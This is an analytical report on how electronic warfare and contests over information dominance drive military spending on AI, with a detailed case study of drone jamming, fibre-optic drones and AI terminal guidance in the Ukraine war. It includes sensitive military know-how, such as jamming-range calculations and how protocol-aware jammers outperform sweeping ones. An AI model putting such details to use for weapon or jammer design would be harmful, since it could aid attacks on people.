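# Electronic warfare and information dominance as drivers of military AI investment

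## Electronic warfare, information dominance and the ways they create demand for AI

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum (including radio, microwaves, infrared and visible light) to attack an opponent, to protect one's own use of the spectrum, and to find and identify emitters. As early as March 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, a Russian radio operator at Port Arthur heard a Japanese destroyer sending aiming corrections to cruisers offshore and tried to jam the signals with his own transmitter. Modern forces depend far more on the spectrum. Radio carries their orders and the pictures from their drones, radar finds aircraft and ships, satellites supply position and time, and data links connect the units that see a target to those that can hit it.

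Artificial intelligence matters in electronic warfare because software aboard a weapon or inside a radio can sometimes do work that would otherwise require an unbroken connection. Governments that buy military AI often give this as a reason. It is harder to determine how much of the spending it accounts for and whether rivals are driving up one another's spending, and doing so requires some understanding of the engineering first.

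### Attack, protection and support

The American doctrine publication *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2020) divides electronic warfare into three parts. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy, or missiles that home on a transmitter, to degrade or destroy an enemy's ability to fight. Electronic protection keeps friendly equipment working despite interference, through measures such as radios that change frequency, shielding, and "wartime reserve modes", which are settings that a force keeps secret until the fighting starts. In electronic support, a commander's own units search for, intercept, identify and locate emissions for immediate use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) describes support as cataloguing friendly and enemy emissions to protect friendly forces or to plan how to deny the enemy the spectrum.

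The boundary between attack and protection can be confusing. A jammer bolted to a tank to stop incoming drones has a defensive purpose, but it counts as attack because it denies the enemy use of the spectrum. The drone radio that resists the jammer counts as protection.

Jamming drowns a receiver in unwanted signal so that it cannot use the wanted one. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that in satellite navigation, a jammed receiver can no longer work out its position, so the vehicle switches to another mode, such as inertial navigation or matching the terrain below. A spoofed receiver keeps producing a position, velocity or time, but it is wrong. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple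 form of spoofing called "meaconing", in which the attacker re-transmits a genuine satellite signal after a delay and so does not have to forge one.

### The arithmetic of a jammed link

The textbook extract in GlobalSpec's *EW 102* stresses that a jammer acts on the receiver, not the transmitter, which determines where the jamming power has to arrive. A remotely piloted drone receives commands from the operator and sends video back to a receiver at the ground station. Jamming the commands therefore means reaching the drone, while jamming the video means reaching the operator's antenna, which may be many kilometres behind the front.

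Whether the jamming succeeds depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio, the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver. In free space, radio power thins out with the square of distance. If the antenna gains are equal, the ratio is therefore:

J/S = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Teaching slides from the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* invert the ratio, putting signal over jamming, and include antenna gains, which matter a good deal in practice. In the Academy's exercise, a 2 kW jammer faces a 1 kW transmitter. The jammer has twice the power, but its antenna has a gain of 20 against the transmitter's 3, so its overall advantage is about thirteen to one.

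Suppose a drone with a 1 W control link is flying towards a target that has a 10 W jammer beside it. The drone's receiver can tolerate jamming 100 times stronger than the signal, and the drone is 5 km from its operator when the link fails. The jammer is ten times as powerful as the link, so the other factor of ten must come from the jammer being closer to the drone. The link fails when (5 ÷ jammer distance in km)² equals 10, which puts the drone about 1.6 km from the jammer. At 20 m/s, it must fly the last 79 seconds or so without its operator.

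Because of the square in the formula, large changes in jammer power or receiver tolerance produce smaller changes in the jammer's range. Raising the jammer's power tenfold, to 100 W, moves the point of failure out to 5 km and lengthens the blind stretch to 250 seconds. Against the original jammer, a receiver that tolerated jamming 10,000 times stronger than the signal would cut the blind stretch to about eight seconds. Better radios can therefore remove much of the need for autonomy, at least until the defender buys a more powerful jammer or a second one.

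Free space is also a generous assumption near the ground. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, uses a "two-ray" formula, which accounts for reflection off the earth's surface and has power falling with the fourth power of distance. For the drone above, with operator and jammer antennas at equal height, this formula moves the point of failure out to about 2.8 km and the blind stretch to 141 seconds. In Warrington's example, two ground radios stand 3 km apart, with a jammer 4 km from one of them. The jamming arrives about twice as strong as the signal, and the radios have to move within 2.5 km of each other before the signal equals it, an effect known as "burn-through". Moving the jammer one kilometre nearer shrinks that distance to 1.9 km. Real terrain and buildings, which the two-ray formula ignores, would change all these numbers.

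A radar pulse travels out and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while a jamming signal travels one way and weakens only with the square. An aircraft that jams a radar therefore loses its protection as it gets close. A drone flying toward a jammer has the opposite problem, because its radio link is most reliable at launch and fails near the target, where aiming matters most.

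### Why satellite navigation is easy to overpower

Satellite navigation is the extreme case of the same arithmetic because the satellites are some 20,000 km away. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (Clements and Clements, 2025) compares the signal on the ground to, at most, a 50 W light bulb seen from 2,000 km. *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a presentation on the website of the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), gives the minimum power that GPS specifies for its civilian signal under open sky as −158.5 dBW, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A second UNOOSA presentation calculates that the signal received from an ordinary mobile phone a kilometre away is over a million times stronger.

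At the receiver, the signal from a 1 W jammer 10 km away with a clear line of sight is some 16,000 times stronger than that minimum satellite signal. Clements and Clements report that small jammers sell for as little as $10 and that drivers use them to defeat tracking units. They also describe a New Jersey man who was fined $32,000 in 2013 after his jammer disrupted operations at Newark Airport. Near war zones, the interference covers whole regions and affects civilian ships and airliners that are not its targets.

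GPS receivers have some built-in defence against jamming. GPS satellites use a code that the receiver knows to spread their message over a much wider band than it needs. Decoding concentrates the signal again and spreads out the jamming. This "spread spectrum" technique lets a receiver work with a signal weaker than the background noise. It makes jamming harder, but still not difficult.

### Information dominance and the kill chain

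Losing one link rarely matters much to a campaign. Commanders care about the combined effect of many links, which they describe in terms of information dominance, or information superiority. This means being able to sense, communicate and decide while the opponent largely cannot.

Official definitions of information dominance vary. The US *Navy Strategy for Achieving Information Dominance*, written for 2013 to 2017, defined it as the operational advantage that comes from fully integrating the Navy's own information functions. It based the idea on assured command and control, battlespace awareness, and "integrated fires", meaning physical strikes combined with electronic and cyber attack. Unlike the Navy's definition, a US Army manual's chapter on *Information Superiority* includes the adversary, describing an advantage in collecting, processing and passing on information while exploiting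 or denying the adversary's ability to do the same. The UK Ministry of Defence conceded in a doctrine note, since withdrawn, that its own people had no consensus on what the term meant.

The Army's version is more useful for explaining budgets because it makes the advantage relative. A state can gain by improving its own information or by damaging its opponent's, and either puts the opponent at a disadvantage that gives it a reason to spend. The term "dominance" overstates what forces usually expect to achieve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define superiority in the spectrum as enough control to operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference, which is a local and temporary condition.

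A military turns information into strikes through the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. US airmen have used a six-step version since the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American think tank that argues for air and space power, calls completing the steps "closing" the chain. It argues that no number of aircraft, ships or sensors helps a force that cannot close the chain fast enough and often enough. Every step depends on the electromagnetic spectrum. Radar finds the target, satellite navigation fixes its position, a data link passes the track to whoever decides whether to strike, another link guides the weapon, and a camera feed shows whether it hit.

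A defender who jams a chain of this kind can halve the attacker's effectiveness without stopping any step outright. If each of six steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. If interference lowers each step's success rate to eight in ten, the chain succeeds about 26 per cent of the time.

### Three routes from denial to spending on AI

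Electronic warfare creates demand for AI most directly by making drones need autonomy that works without a link. If a drone loses contact with its operator 1.6 km from the target, an onboard system has to finish the flight. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communication security, observes that losing the control and video links is far more serious for a less autonomous drone than for an autonomous one, which carries on with its mission.

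A decades-old autopilot can hold a heading for 79 seconds without AI, and that may be enough to hit a bridge or a fuel tank. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s, however, will travel nearly 800 metres in that time. Terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, then has to recognise the vehicle in a camera image, track it as the view changes, and correct the course. This calls for machine learning, which drone makers in Ukraine have been adding to their aircraft. Jamming of satellite navigation also creates demand for software that works out a position by comparing what a camera sees with stored images of the ground.

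Autonomy of this sort is designed on the assumption that the link will fail. Other spending goes towards putting machine learning inside jammers, radars and radios to win the contest in the spectrum itself. This is usually called cognitive electronic warfare. The equipment learns to recognise signals and chooses a response during an engagement. Warrington distinguishes a reactive jammer, which transmits as soon as it senses a signal it is meant to block, from a cognitive one, which uses machine learning to improve that reaction.

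Knowing a signal's structure is militarily valuable because it lets a jammer work with less power. *UAV Traffic Management* recounts an experiment by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, who built a jammer around a simple software-defined radio that exploited the known structure of two common drone-control protocols. At the same power, it worked from 2.4 times as far away as a jammer that swept across the band against one protocol, and 5.7 times as far against the other. By the inverse-square rule, the sweeping jammer would need roughly six and thirty-two times the power to match those distances. Engineers supplied the knowledge by hand in this experiment. The case for machine learning is that an enemy's signals will be unfamiliar and will change faster than engineers can study them.

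On the protective side, Marata and colleagues review work on navigation receivers that learn to detect and classify interference. One neural network identified the type of interference with about 99 per cent accuracy, and another averaged 95 per cent across nine types. These are good figures for interference that resembles the training data, but the reviewers report that existing methods generalise poorly to new types, which military users most need to handle. They also report that far less work has gone into using AI to remove interference once a receiver has found it.

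Electronic attack usually leaves a commander with fragments of information, such as a radar track that stops, a drone feed with gaps, or a position report that may be false. Fusion software combines these into one picture, and decision software speeds the response by proposing which weapon to use against which target. The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) argues for replacing single kill chains with a "kill web", in which sensors and weapons can connect in many combinations, so that a strike remains possible after some nodes or networks are lost. Ten sensors, three command posts and ten launchers that can all exchange data offer 300 possible paths. Losing half of the sensors still leaves 150, which is too many for a staff officer with a map to sort through at the speed the concept requires.

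Onboard autonomy reduces a force's dependence on communications, while a kill web increases it, because each extra path is another link that an enemy can jam and the central software is only as good as the data that still get through. A ministry that fears jamming might sensibly buy either or both. In a budget, however, spending on fusion software is weaker evidence of a response to jamming than spending on terminal guidance, because a force with perfect communications would want fusion software too.

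### Answers that need no AI

States can also meet the same threat without machine learning, and some of these methods work very well. A drone that unreels a fibre-optic cable behind it has no radio link to jam, though the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Inertial navigation measures the vehicle's accelerations and needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. More satellites also help, particularly in low orbit, where they are closer to the user and can serve as a second source of position. Arrays of several antennas can filter out interference by direction. Marata and colleagues rate the performance of these arrays as outstanding, but note that they require complex hardware and are sometimes subject to export controls. A force can also destroy the jammer, which reveals its position by transmitting.

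Frequency hopping is the oldest of these defences against jamming in wide use. The transmitter and receiver switch channels together in a secret order. The US military's SINCGARS radio hops 111 times a second, according to U.S. Air Force Academy slides. The protection this gives depends on the type of jammer. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a design for a drone telemetry receiver, models a radio hopping over eight channels. A barrage jammer, which covers the whole band, hits every transmission but has to spread its power thinly. A jammer fixed on a quarter of the channels hits a quarter of the transmissions, and one that sweeps blindly across the band hits about an eighth. A "follower" jammer, which detects each hop and switches to the new channel, can hit a transmission only if the radio stays on that channel longer than the jammer takes to react.

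Older anti-jamming techniques also create demand for AI when they face a follower jammer, which tracks a radio as it changes frequency. Once both sides have agile radios, the advantage goes to whoever recognises and responds faster, and a learning system may do that better than fixed rules. But this happens only in the more sophisticated contests. Where a fibre-optic cable solves the problem, jamming creates demand for cable rather than AI.

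### What counts as a driver

The contest over information is a driver of military AI investment if, without it, the spending would have been smaller, later or different in kind. It need not be the only cause or the largest. A mention of jamming in a speech or procurement document doesn't establish that the contest affected spending, because officials have good reason to link a programme they already want to a threat that legislators take seriously.

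Forces have jammed one another since 1904, but large military budgets for AI are recent, so jamming alone cannot explain why spending rose when it did. Either electronic warfare became much more intense, or something else changed and made AI a plausible solution to an old problem.

Progress in commercial AI is the leading alternative to electronic warfare as an explanation for military AI investment. Companies developed capable image recognition, and the small chips that run it, for phones, cars and data centres. Armed forces could then buy cheaply what they could not have built. If this supply explains most of the spending, military purchases should follow commercial advances by a year or two, regardless of how much the enemy uses jamming.

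Labour shortages, like jamming, create demand for military AI, and the two motives are hard to separate. Assigning one pilot to each drone and one analyst to each video feed is difficult for a country short of recruits. The U.S. Navy's strategy already warned that unmanned vehicles would produce more data than it could turn into intelligence without more people and more systems. Software that lets one operator supervise ten drones saves labour even when there is no jamming, and it also keeps working when the link is broken. Cost is a further motive, since a cheap airframe with good software may do the work of a far more expensive missile. That saving can appeal to a finance ministry regardless of electronic warfare.

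Industrial policy and prestige have less to do with the battlefield. A government may fund military AI because it wants a domestic AI industry and defence is the budget it controls. Its spending is then likely to depend more on where firms are located than on what military units need. A government may also want to be seen as a leading power in AI, and is then likely to favour announcements, demonstrations and high-profile systems over the routine work of fitting guidance modules to thousands of drones.

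Several of these explanations can apply to the same purchase. A terminal-guidance module may exist because phone makers drove down the price of the chip, appeal to a general because pilots are scarce, and get funded because the enemy uses jamming. The effect of jamming on demand is easiest to judge where a substitute exists. If fibre-optic control lets pilots reach the same targets despite jamming, a force that was buying terminal guidance only because of jamming should buy less of it for those missions. If its orders hold steady, labour, cost or the ready supply of software probably explains more of the demand than jamming does.

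## Evidence from the front line: jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has become the main place where cheap machine vision is used in combat under heavy jamming. Both armies fly huge numbers of small drones and jam each other's, and both have tried several remedies for jamming, some with AI and some without. Observers can therefore see roughly when each remedy appeared and what alternatives existed then. The figures need to be read with care because most come from people who fly the drones, build them or speak for the governments that buy them.

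Much of the evidence concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show its camera view. Most FPV drones carry an explosive charge and explode on the target. Fixed-wing drones fly farther. "Middle-strike" types reach up to about 200 km behind the front, and the largest reach well over 1,000 km.

### Losses to jamming

In spring 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), describes what followed. Russia deployed truck-mounted jammers. By autumn, Ukrainian crews had added amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, which extended the drones' range to 10.5 km. First-person-view (FPV) drones arrived in early 2023. Over that year, jammers shrank from multi-tonne vehicles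 to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg, and signals-intelligence units began identifying drone frequencies so the jammers could target them.

The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The figure did not separate jammed drones from those that crashed or were shot down, though people often quote it as a measure of Russian jamming. It is also out of date. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's average consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month.

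Jamming also made guided artillery less accurate. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the accuracy of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided shell, fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. If accuracy here means the share of shells that hit, gun crews needed about 17 shells per hit, up from about 1.4. The figures come from an interview with experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian fund, and firing records might show different ones. But the fall is so steep that even if the figures are far off, the shell would still have lost most of its value.

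The most detailed public count of drone losses covers a single team. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer FPV operator in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. He recorded that the drone hit its intended target and detonated in 43 per cent of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent.

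These figures allow a rough estimate of how much jamming lowered the team's success rate. Of the 69 per cent of sorties that enemy jammers did not bring down, about 62 per cent hit their targets. If the jammed sorties had done as well, the overall success rate would have risen from 43 to 62 per cent, an increase of a little under half. This estimate understates the effect of jamming, because the team also turned down missions when it expected interference, bad weather or technical trouble. Jajcay puts the success rate at between 20 and 30 per cent with those missions included. Even if jamming had caused every refusal, removing it would have raised success only two- to threefold. The remaining failures had other causes, including pilot error, faulty parts and hills that blocked the radio signal.

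### New frequencies and fibre-optic cable

A drone crew can often escape a jammer by switching to a frequency the jammer does not cover. In 2023, according to Molloy, FPV drones mainly used two control bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz. Defenders need many more jammers to cover this wider range, and Molloy reports persistent gaps in coverage along the front.

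Crews also began replacing analogue video with digital links that hop between frequencies. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch the analogue video. The switch was uneven. One of Molloy's interviewees describes a general transition, while Jajcay said digital links and frequency hopping were still rare in mid-2025. In his sector, up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a crew sometimes waited half an hour for one to come free.

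Fibre-optic drones moved the control link from radio to cable. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", documented a Russian FPV drone flying on a cable on 7 March 2024. Molloy reports that Ukrainian teams copied it within a week. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that their company had already built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 m of cable cost $1,000. A lack of cheap cable held the technology back, and Kostiuk and colleagues date Russia's expansion of production to November 2024.

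By January 2026 fibre-optic drones typically flew 15 to 25 km, and Molloy cites reports of much longer flights since then. They can enter buildings and basements where a radio signal would fail. Defenders have to destroy them physically, often with shotguns. In the Kursk region, the risk of catching the cable on trees forced Russian drones to fly slowly enough for soldiers to shoot them down. Jajcay, who did not fly fibre-optic drones himself, met several operators who resisted using them because they are harder to fly and cannot circle a target without tangling the cable.

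Price has also become a limit on fibre-optic drones. In May 2026, the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reported that the price of a 50 km spool of cable had risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Both countries import most of their cable from China. It is unclear which army relies on cable more. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on it than Russia, but StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) says, without giving a source, that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones are fibre-guided, compared with 24 per cent of Russia's. On StrategyPage's figures, at least two-thirds of each side's drones fly without a cable and need another form of protection from jamming.

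### How terminal guidance works

FPV pilots already had a crude way of coping with a lost link. They climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way. Jajcay notes that this is much less precise against a doorway or a window. It also works poorly against moving targets.

With terminal guidance, software steers a drone that would otherwise be carried toward its target by momentum alone. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the video, then marks it. Many times a second, the software finds the marked object in a new camera image, measures how far off course the drone is, and corrects its course.

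The tracking software can lose its lock when a target drives behind a tree or into smoke, turns so that its outline changes, or passes a similar-looking vehicle. The tracker may then settle on the wrong object or on a patch of background. The pilot can take over if the link still works, but the drone misses if a jammer has cut it.

Some of these systems use very little AI. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish basic trackers, which follow a patch of contrast and need no training, from systems that use machine learning to recognise types of object and stay locked on to a target in cluttered scenes. They argue that simple computer vision currently does better in the last seconds of a strike because it is fast, predictable and needs little computing power. Ukrainians commonly call both kinds "AI", so a count of AI drones may include many with software that would have been familiar to engineers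 twenty years ago.

A few hundred metres of autonomy can be enough to carry a drone through the area a portable jammer covers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). According to the study, the portable jammers that protect Russian vehicles and positions have a range of roughly 200 to 300 m. Drones can now recognise a target and lock onto it from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 m, so the pilot can hand over control before the drone enters the jammed area. At 20 m/s the drone crosses the last 300 m in 15 seconds. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 150 m.

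A stronger jammer can still defeat the method by cutting the video before the pilot has found anything to mark. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, partly solves this with a "cruise control" mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area and the pilot can take over again. According to CSIS, this feature alone significantly improves the chances of success. It is an autopilot function that requires no machine learning, so some of the benefit that people attribute to AI may come from much older technology.

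### Navigation without satellites

A long-range drone has to track its position for hours before it reaches a target. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones bound for Russia have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the border, where satellite navigation is unreliable.

For visual navigation, the crew loads satellite images and terrain data into the drone's computer before the flight. The software works out the drone's position when the camera's view matches them. Between matches, it can estimate movement from how the ground shifts from one image to the next, but small errors add up, so the drone needs a new match from time to time. It also needs a clear view of recognisable ground, which it may not have in fog, in snow or over open water. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its camera-based system at first worked only below 30 m because too few visual features on the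 ground were visible from higher up. Better software and more data raised the limit to 300 m.

CSIS describes Ukraine's Lyutyi drone as reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. The drone can fly parts of its route autonomously, but a human operator mainly controls the final approach. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, a person flies most of the route and software finishes it. These two kinds of autonomy counter different kinds of jamming, and a force may buy one without needing the other.

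Russia has moved in the same direction. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported in October that the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, can navigate using stored images of terrain. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* describes two jamming "domes" over Kyiv that stop Shaheds relying on GPS or radio control, while autonomous ones still reach the city. Both accounts rely on Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence minister and also documented the first Russian fibre-optic drone. He is well placed to know, but his prominence means that several apparently separate reports about Russian technology depend on his judgement.

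Russia has also responded to satellite jamming with better hardware. Kostiuk and colleagues report that its navigation receivers now use antennas with more elements, which make ordinary broadband jamming largely ineffective and have pushed Ukraine towards spoofing. A drone that relies on pictures of the ground is immune to both. Kostiuk and colleagues also mention automatic guidance in the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles above an area before diving on a target, though they judge that Ukraine leads in applying such guidance to FPV drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* relays similar warnings from Ukrainian experts. UNITED24 is linked to the Ukrainian state, whose officials have some interest in emphasising the threat, but debris from drones that reach Ukraine gives them unusually direct evidence of what Russia has fitted.

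### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

The most widely cited figure on the benefits of autonomy comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. But the same study reports a rise in the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, which is an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the percentages. The figures did not come from a controlled trial, and the companies had products to sell.

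The choice of baseline matters even more. CSIS notes elsewhere that highly skilled pilots without AI typically succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. The software seems to help novices far more than experts, as one would expect if it supplies some of the skill novices lack.

Jajcay's figures also suggest that resistance to jamming explains only part of the eightfold gain CSIS reports. His team lost enough sorties to jamming that preventing those losses might have raised its success rate by about half, or two- to threefold on the most generous assumptions. Unless conditions differed greatly between units, much of the gain must come from steadier aim, hitting moving targets and staying on course in the last stretch near the ground, where a radio link often fails even without a jammer.

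Other reports are harder to reconcile. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. But in July, Axe (2026) wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Both could be right if drones without terminal guidance do worse each year while those with it do well. They may also be describing different periods, since Makarchuk's remark has no clear date.

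A fair comparison would randomly assign pilots of similar skill to drones with or without the software, in the same sector and weeks and against similar targets. It would count refused missions, failed launches and dud warheads as well as misses. A third group would fly fibre-optic drones, and a fourth would fly drones with only the autopilot that holds a course. These extra groups, along with records of when jamming was present, would show how much of the gain comes from resisting jamming and how much from helping ordinary pilots perform better. An army at war has little reason to withhold a useful device from half its crews for an experiment, but it could compare units that have received the device with those still waiting for it.

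Commanders would have good reason to buy terminal-guidance modules for FPV drones even if the makers had exaggerated their effect several times over. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module costs around $50 to $100. Jajcay puts the materials for one FPV sortie at about $500. For a team that hits 43 per cent of the time, a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the rate to about 52 per cent. If a fibre-optic drone with 10 km of cable doubles the cost of a sortie, as Jajcay's prices suggest, it has to raise the rate to 86 per cent to break even. However, the calculation leaves out training and any other equipment the module needs, and a fibre-optic drone may reach targets that no radio drone can.

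### How many drones carry the software

In 2024, according to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Axe dates the large-scale use of AI on FPV drones to 2025 and on middle-strike drones to 2026.

No reliable public figure exists for the share in 2026. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported in October that "dozens" of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with the company's guidance module built in. Units vary greatly in size and in how many drones they fly, so the number of units is a poor guide to the number of drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts national capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. At that rate of production, fitting one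 drone in ten would take 800,000 modules, or 80 times the number of drones in the 2024 purchase. "Widespread" could describe that level of use or one well below it.

Reports from 2026 agree more closely on what the software does. In a test watched by an NPR reporter, a pilot chose a moving car, the system locked on, and he let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the target. The software takes over for the last 500 m. Litnarovych, citing the British outlet Forces News, also describes drones using machine vision over the final several hundred metres. Valle's Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones into use in Ukraine", 2026) reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until neural networks steered the last part. UNN's Ukrainian news report on drones and missiles, *Без GPS и постоянной связи* ("Without GPS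 or a constant link", 2026), concluded in September that AI could not fully replace the operator.

Middle-strike drones may matter more than these short hand-overs suggest. According to the Kyiv Independent, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt developed the Hornet, which costs around $5,000, flies up to 200 km and can attack targets semi-autonomously. In May 2026, Ukraine's Azov Corps published footage of Hornets hunting supply vehicles as far as 160 km behind the front. No FPV drone's fibre-optic cable reaches anywhere near that distance, so fibre is not an alternative to software for this mission.

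### How long each adaptation took

How fast the contest appears to move depends on whether one counts a new technology from its first working example or from when most units have it. The table gives approximate intervals based on dates in Kostiuk and colleagues, Molloy, CSIS and Axe.

| Pressure | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-mounted Russian jammers, 2022 | Amplifiers, remote antennas and extra batteries by autumn 2022 | A few months |
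| Jamming of the two main control bands, 2023 | Links across 300 to 1,200 MHz, 2024 to 2025 | One to two years |
| First documented Russian fibre-optic drone, March 2024 | Ukrainian copy | One week |
| Demand for fibre-optic drones, from March 2024 | Russian production expands, November 2024 | Eight months |
| Small jammers near the target, 2023 | Terminal guidance: first bulk purchase in 2024, large-scale use from 2025 | One to two years |
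| Changing defences against long-range drones | Major modifications to Ukrainian drones | Four to six weeks each |

Engineers can copy a device in days if the parts exist, but building a supply chain, rewriting procurement rules and training crews takes far longer. Settings, tactics and software change every week, a timescale one of Molloy's interviewees also uses. Terminal guidance, however, took one to two years to go from an obvious need to common equipment, even in a country fighting for survival.

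Software also appeals because it is slower to copy than hardware, an advantage that has little to do with jamming. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy hardware within weeks, while encryption makes onboard software take much longer to reproduce. Good software may therefore keep its advantage longer than a better antenna would, provided that its makers keep retraining it as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

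### Did jamming cause the purchases?

Ukrainian developers and officials cite jamming as a reason for making drones more autonomous. Makarchuk told Euromaidan Press that Brave1 was already planning for a near future with "no connection between the pilot and UAV on the front line". The head of The Fourth Law's test team, who uses the call sign Stab, told NPR that AI drones are useful because they are hard to jam. Molloy describes terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable as upgrades that followed the disruption of radio control.

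In 2024 the American company Shield AI organised a trial in Ukraine in which its V-BAT reconnaissance drone had to operate against seven powerful jammers at once. The drone passed, then flew 95 km into contested territory and located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military ordered more than 200 of the drones. Russian jamming disrupted Skydio's earlier X2 drone, which used fixed frequencies, and the company's reputation among Ukrainian forces suffered. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

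The shortage of soldiers is a strong competing explanation. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take its soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more of them. CSIS lists jamming as a reason so many drone strikes fail, alongside the difficulty of flying an FPV drone, the loss of signal behind hills and buildings, and the difficulty of hitting a moving target. Terminal guidance helps with all four. It also shortens training. A basic course for a Ukrainian FPV pilot lasts about five weeks, according to Jajcay, and proficiency can take months, while CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

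Saving labour explains other Ukrainian purchases better than jamming does. One interviewee told CSIS that Griselda, a system that analyses intercepted Russian messages and other text, reduces the human work involved by an estimated 99 per cent. That reduction would be useful to analysts even without jamming.

Commercial technology also contributed to drone autonomy. Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, previously ran a company that made AI-equipped cameras for watching pets. Image recognition was already cheap, and the war gave developers like these a new customer for it.

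Fibre-optic cable also protects drones from jamming, so it provides a direct test of how much jamming drove the adoption of terminal guidance. Both technologies spread during 2024 and 2025, which suggests that jamming was not the only motive, but the test is imperfect because cable was expensive, scarce in Ukraine and awkward to use among trees. The rise in cable prices in 2026 allows a better test. If jamming is the main concern, units that relied heavily on cable should now be ordering more guidance modules. If the main problem is a shortage of pilots, the price of cable should make less difference. Orders broken down by unit would settle the question, but neither army is likely to release them during the war.

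Russia seems to have put avoiding jamming ahead of easing its pilot shortage, at least in its FPV units. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's unmanned forces recruited only 16 per cent of their target for students over four months. Yet the newspaper describes heavy Russian investment in fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming but are, if anything, harder to fly. If the pilot shortage had been the main concern, Russia would have had reason to invest in software instead.

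Ukraine also attacks Russian jammers. One of Molloy's interviewees describes sending a single drone to destroy a jamming station before the others follow. An investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian attacks on Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment had risen by 300 per cent in March and April 2026, with nearly 80 systems targeted. Better drones make such strikes easier, so AI may reduce the jamming that later drones face, which would eventually weaken one of the reasons for buying it.

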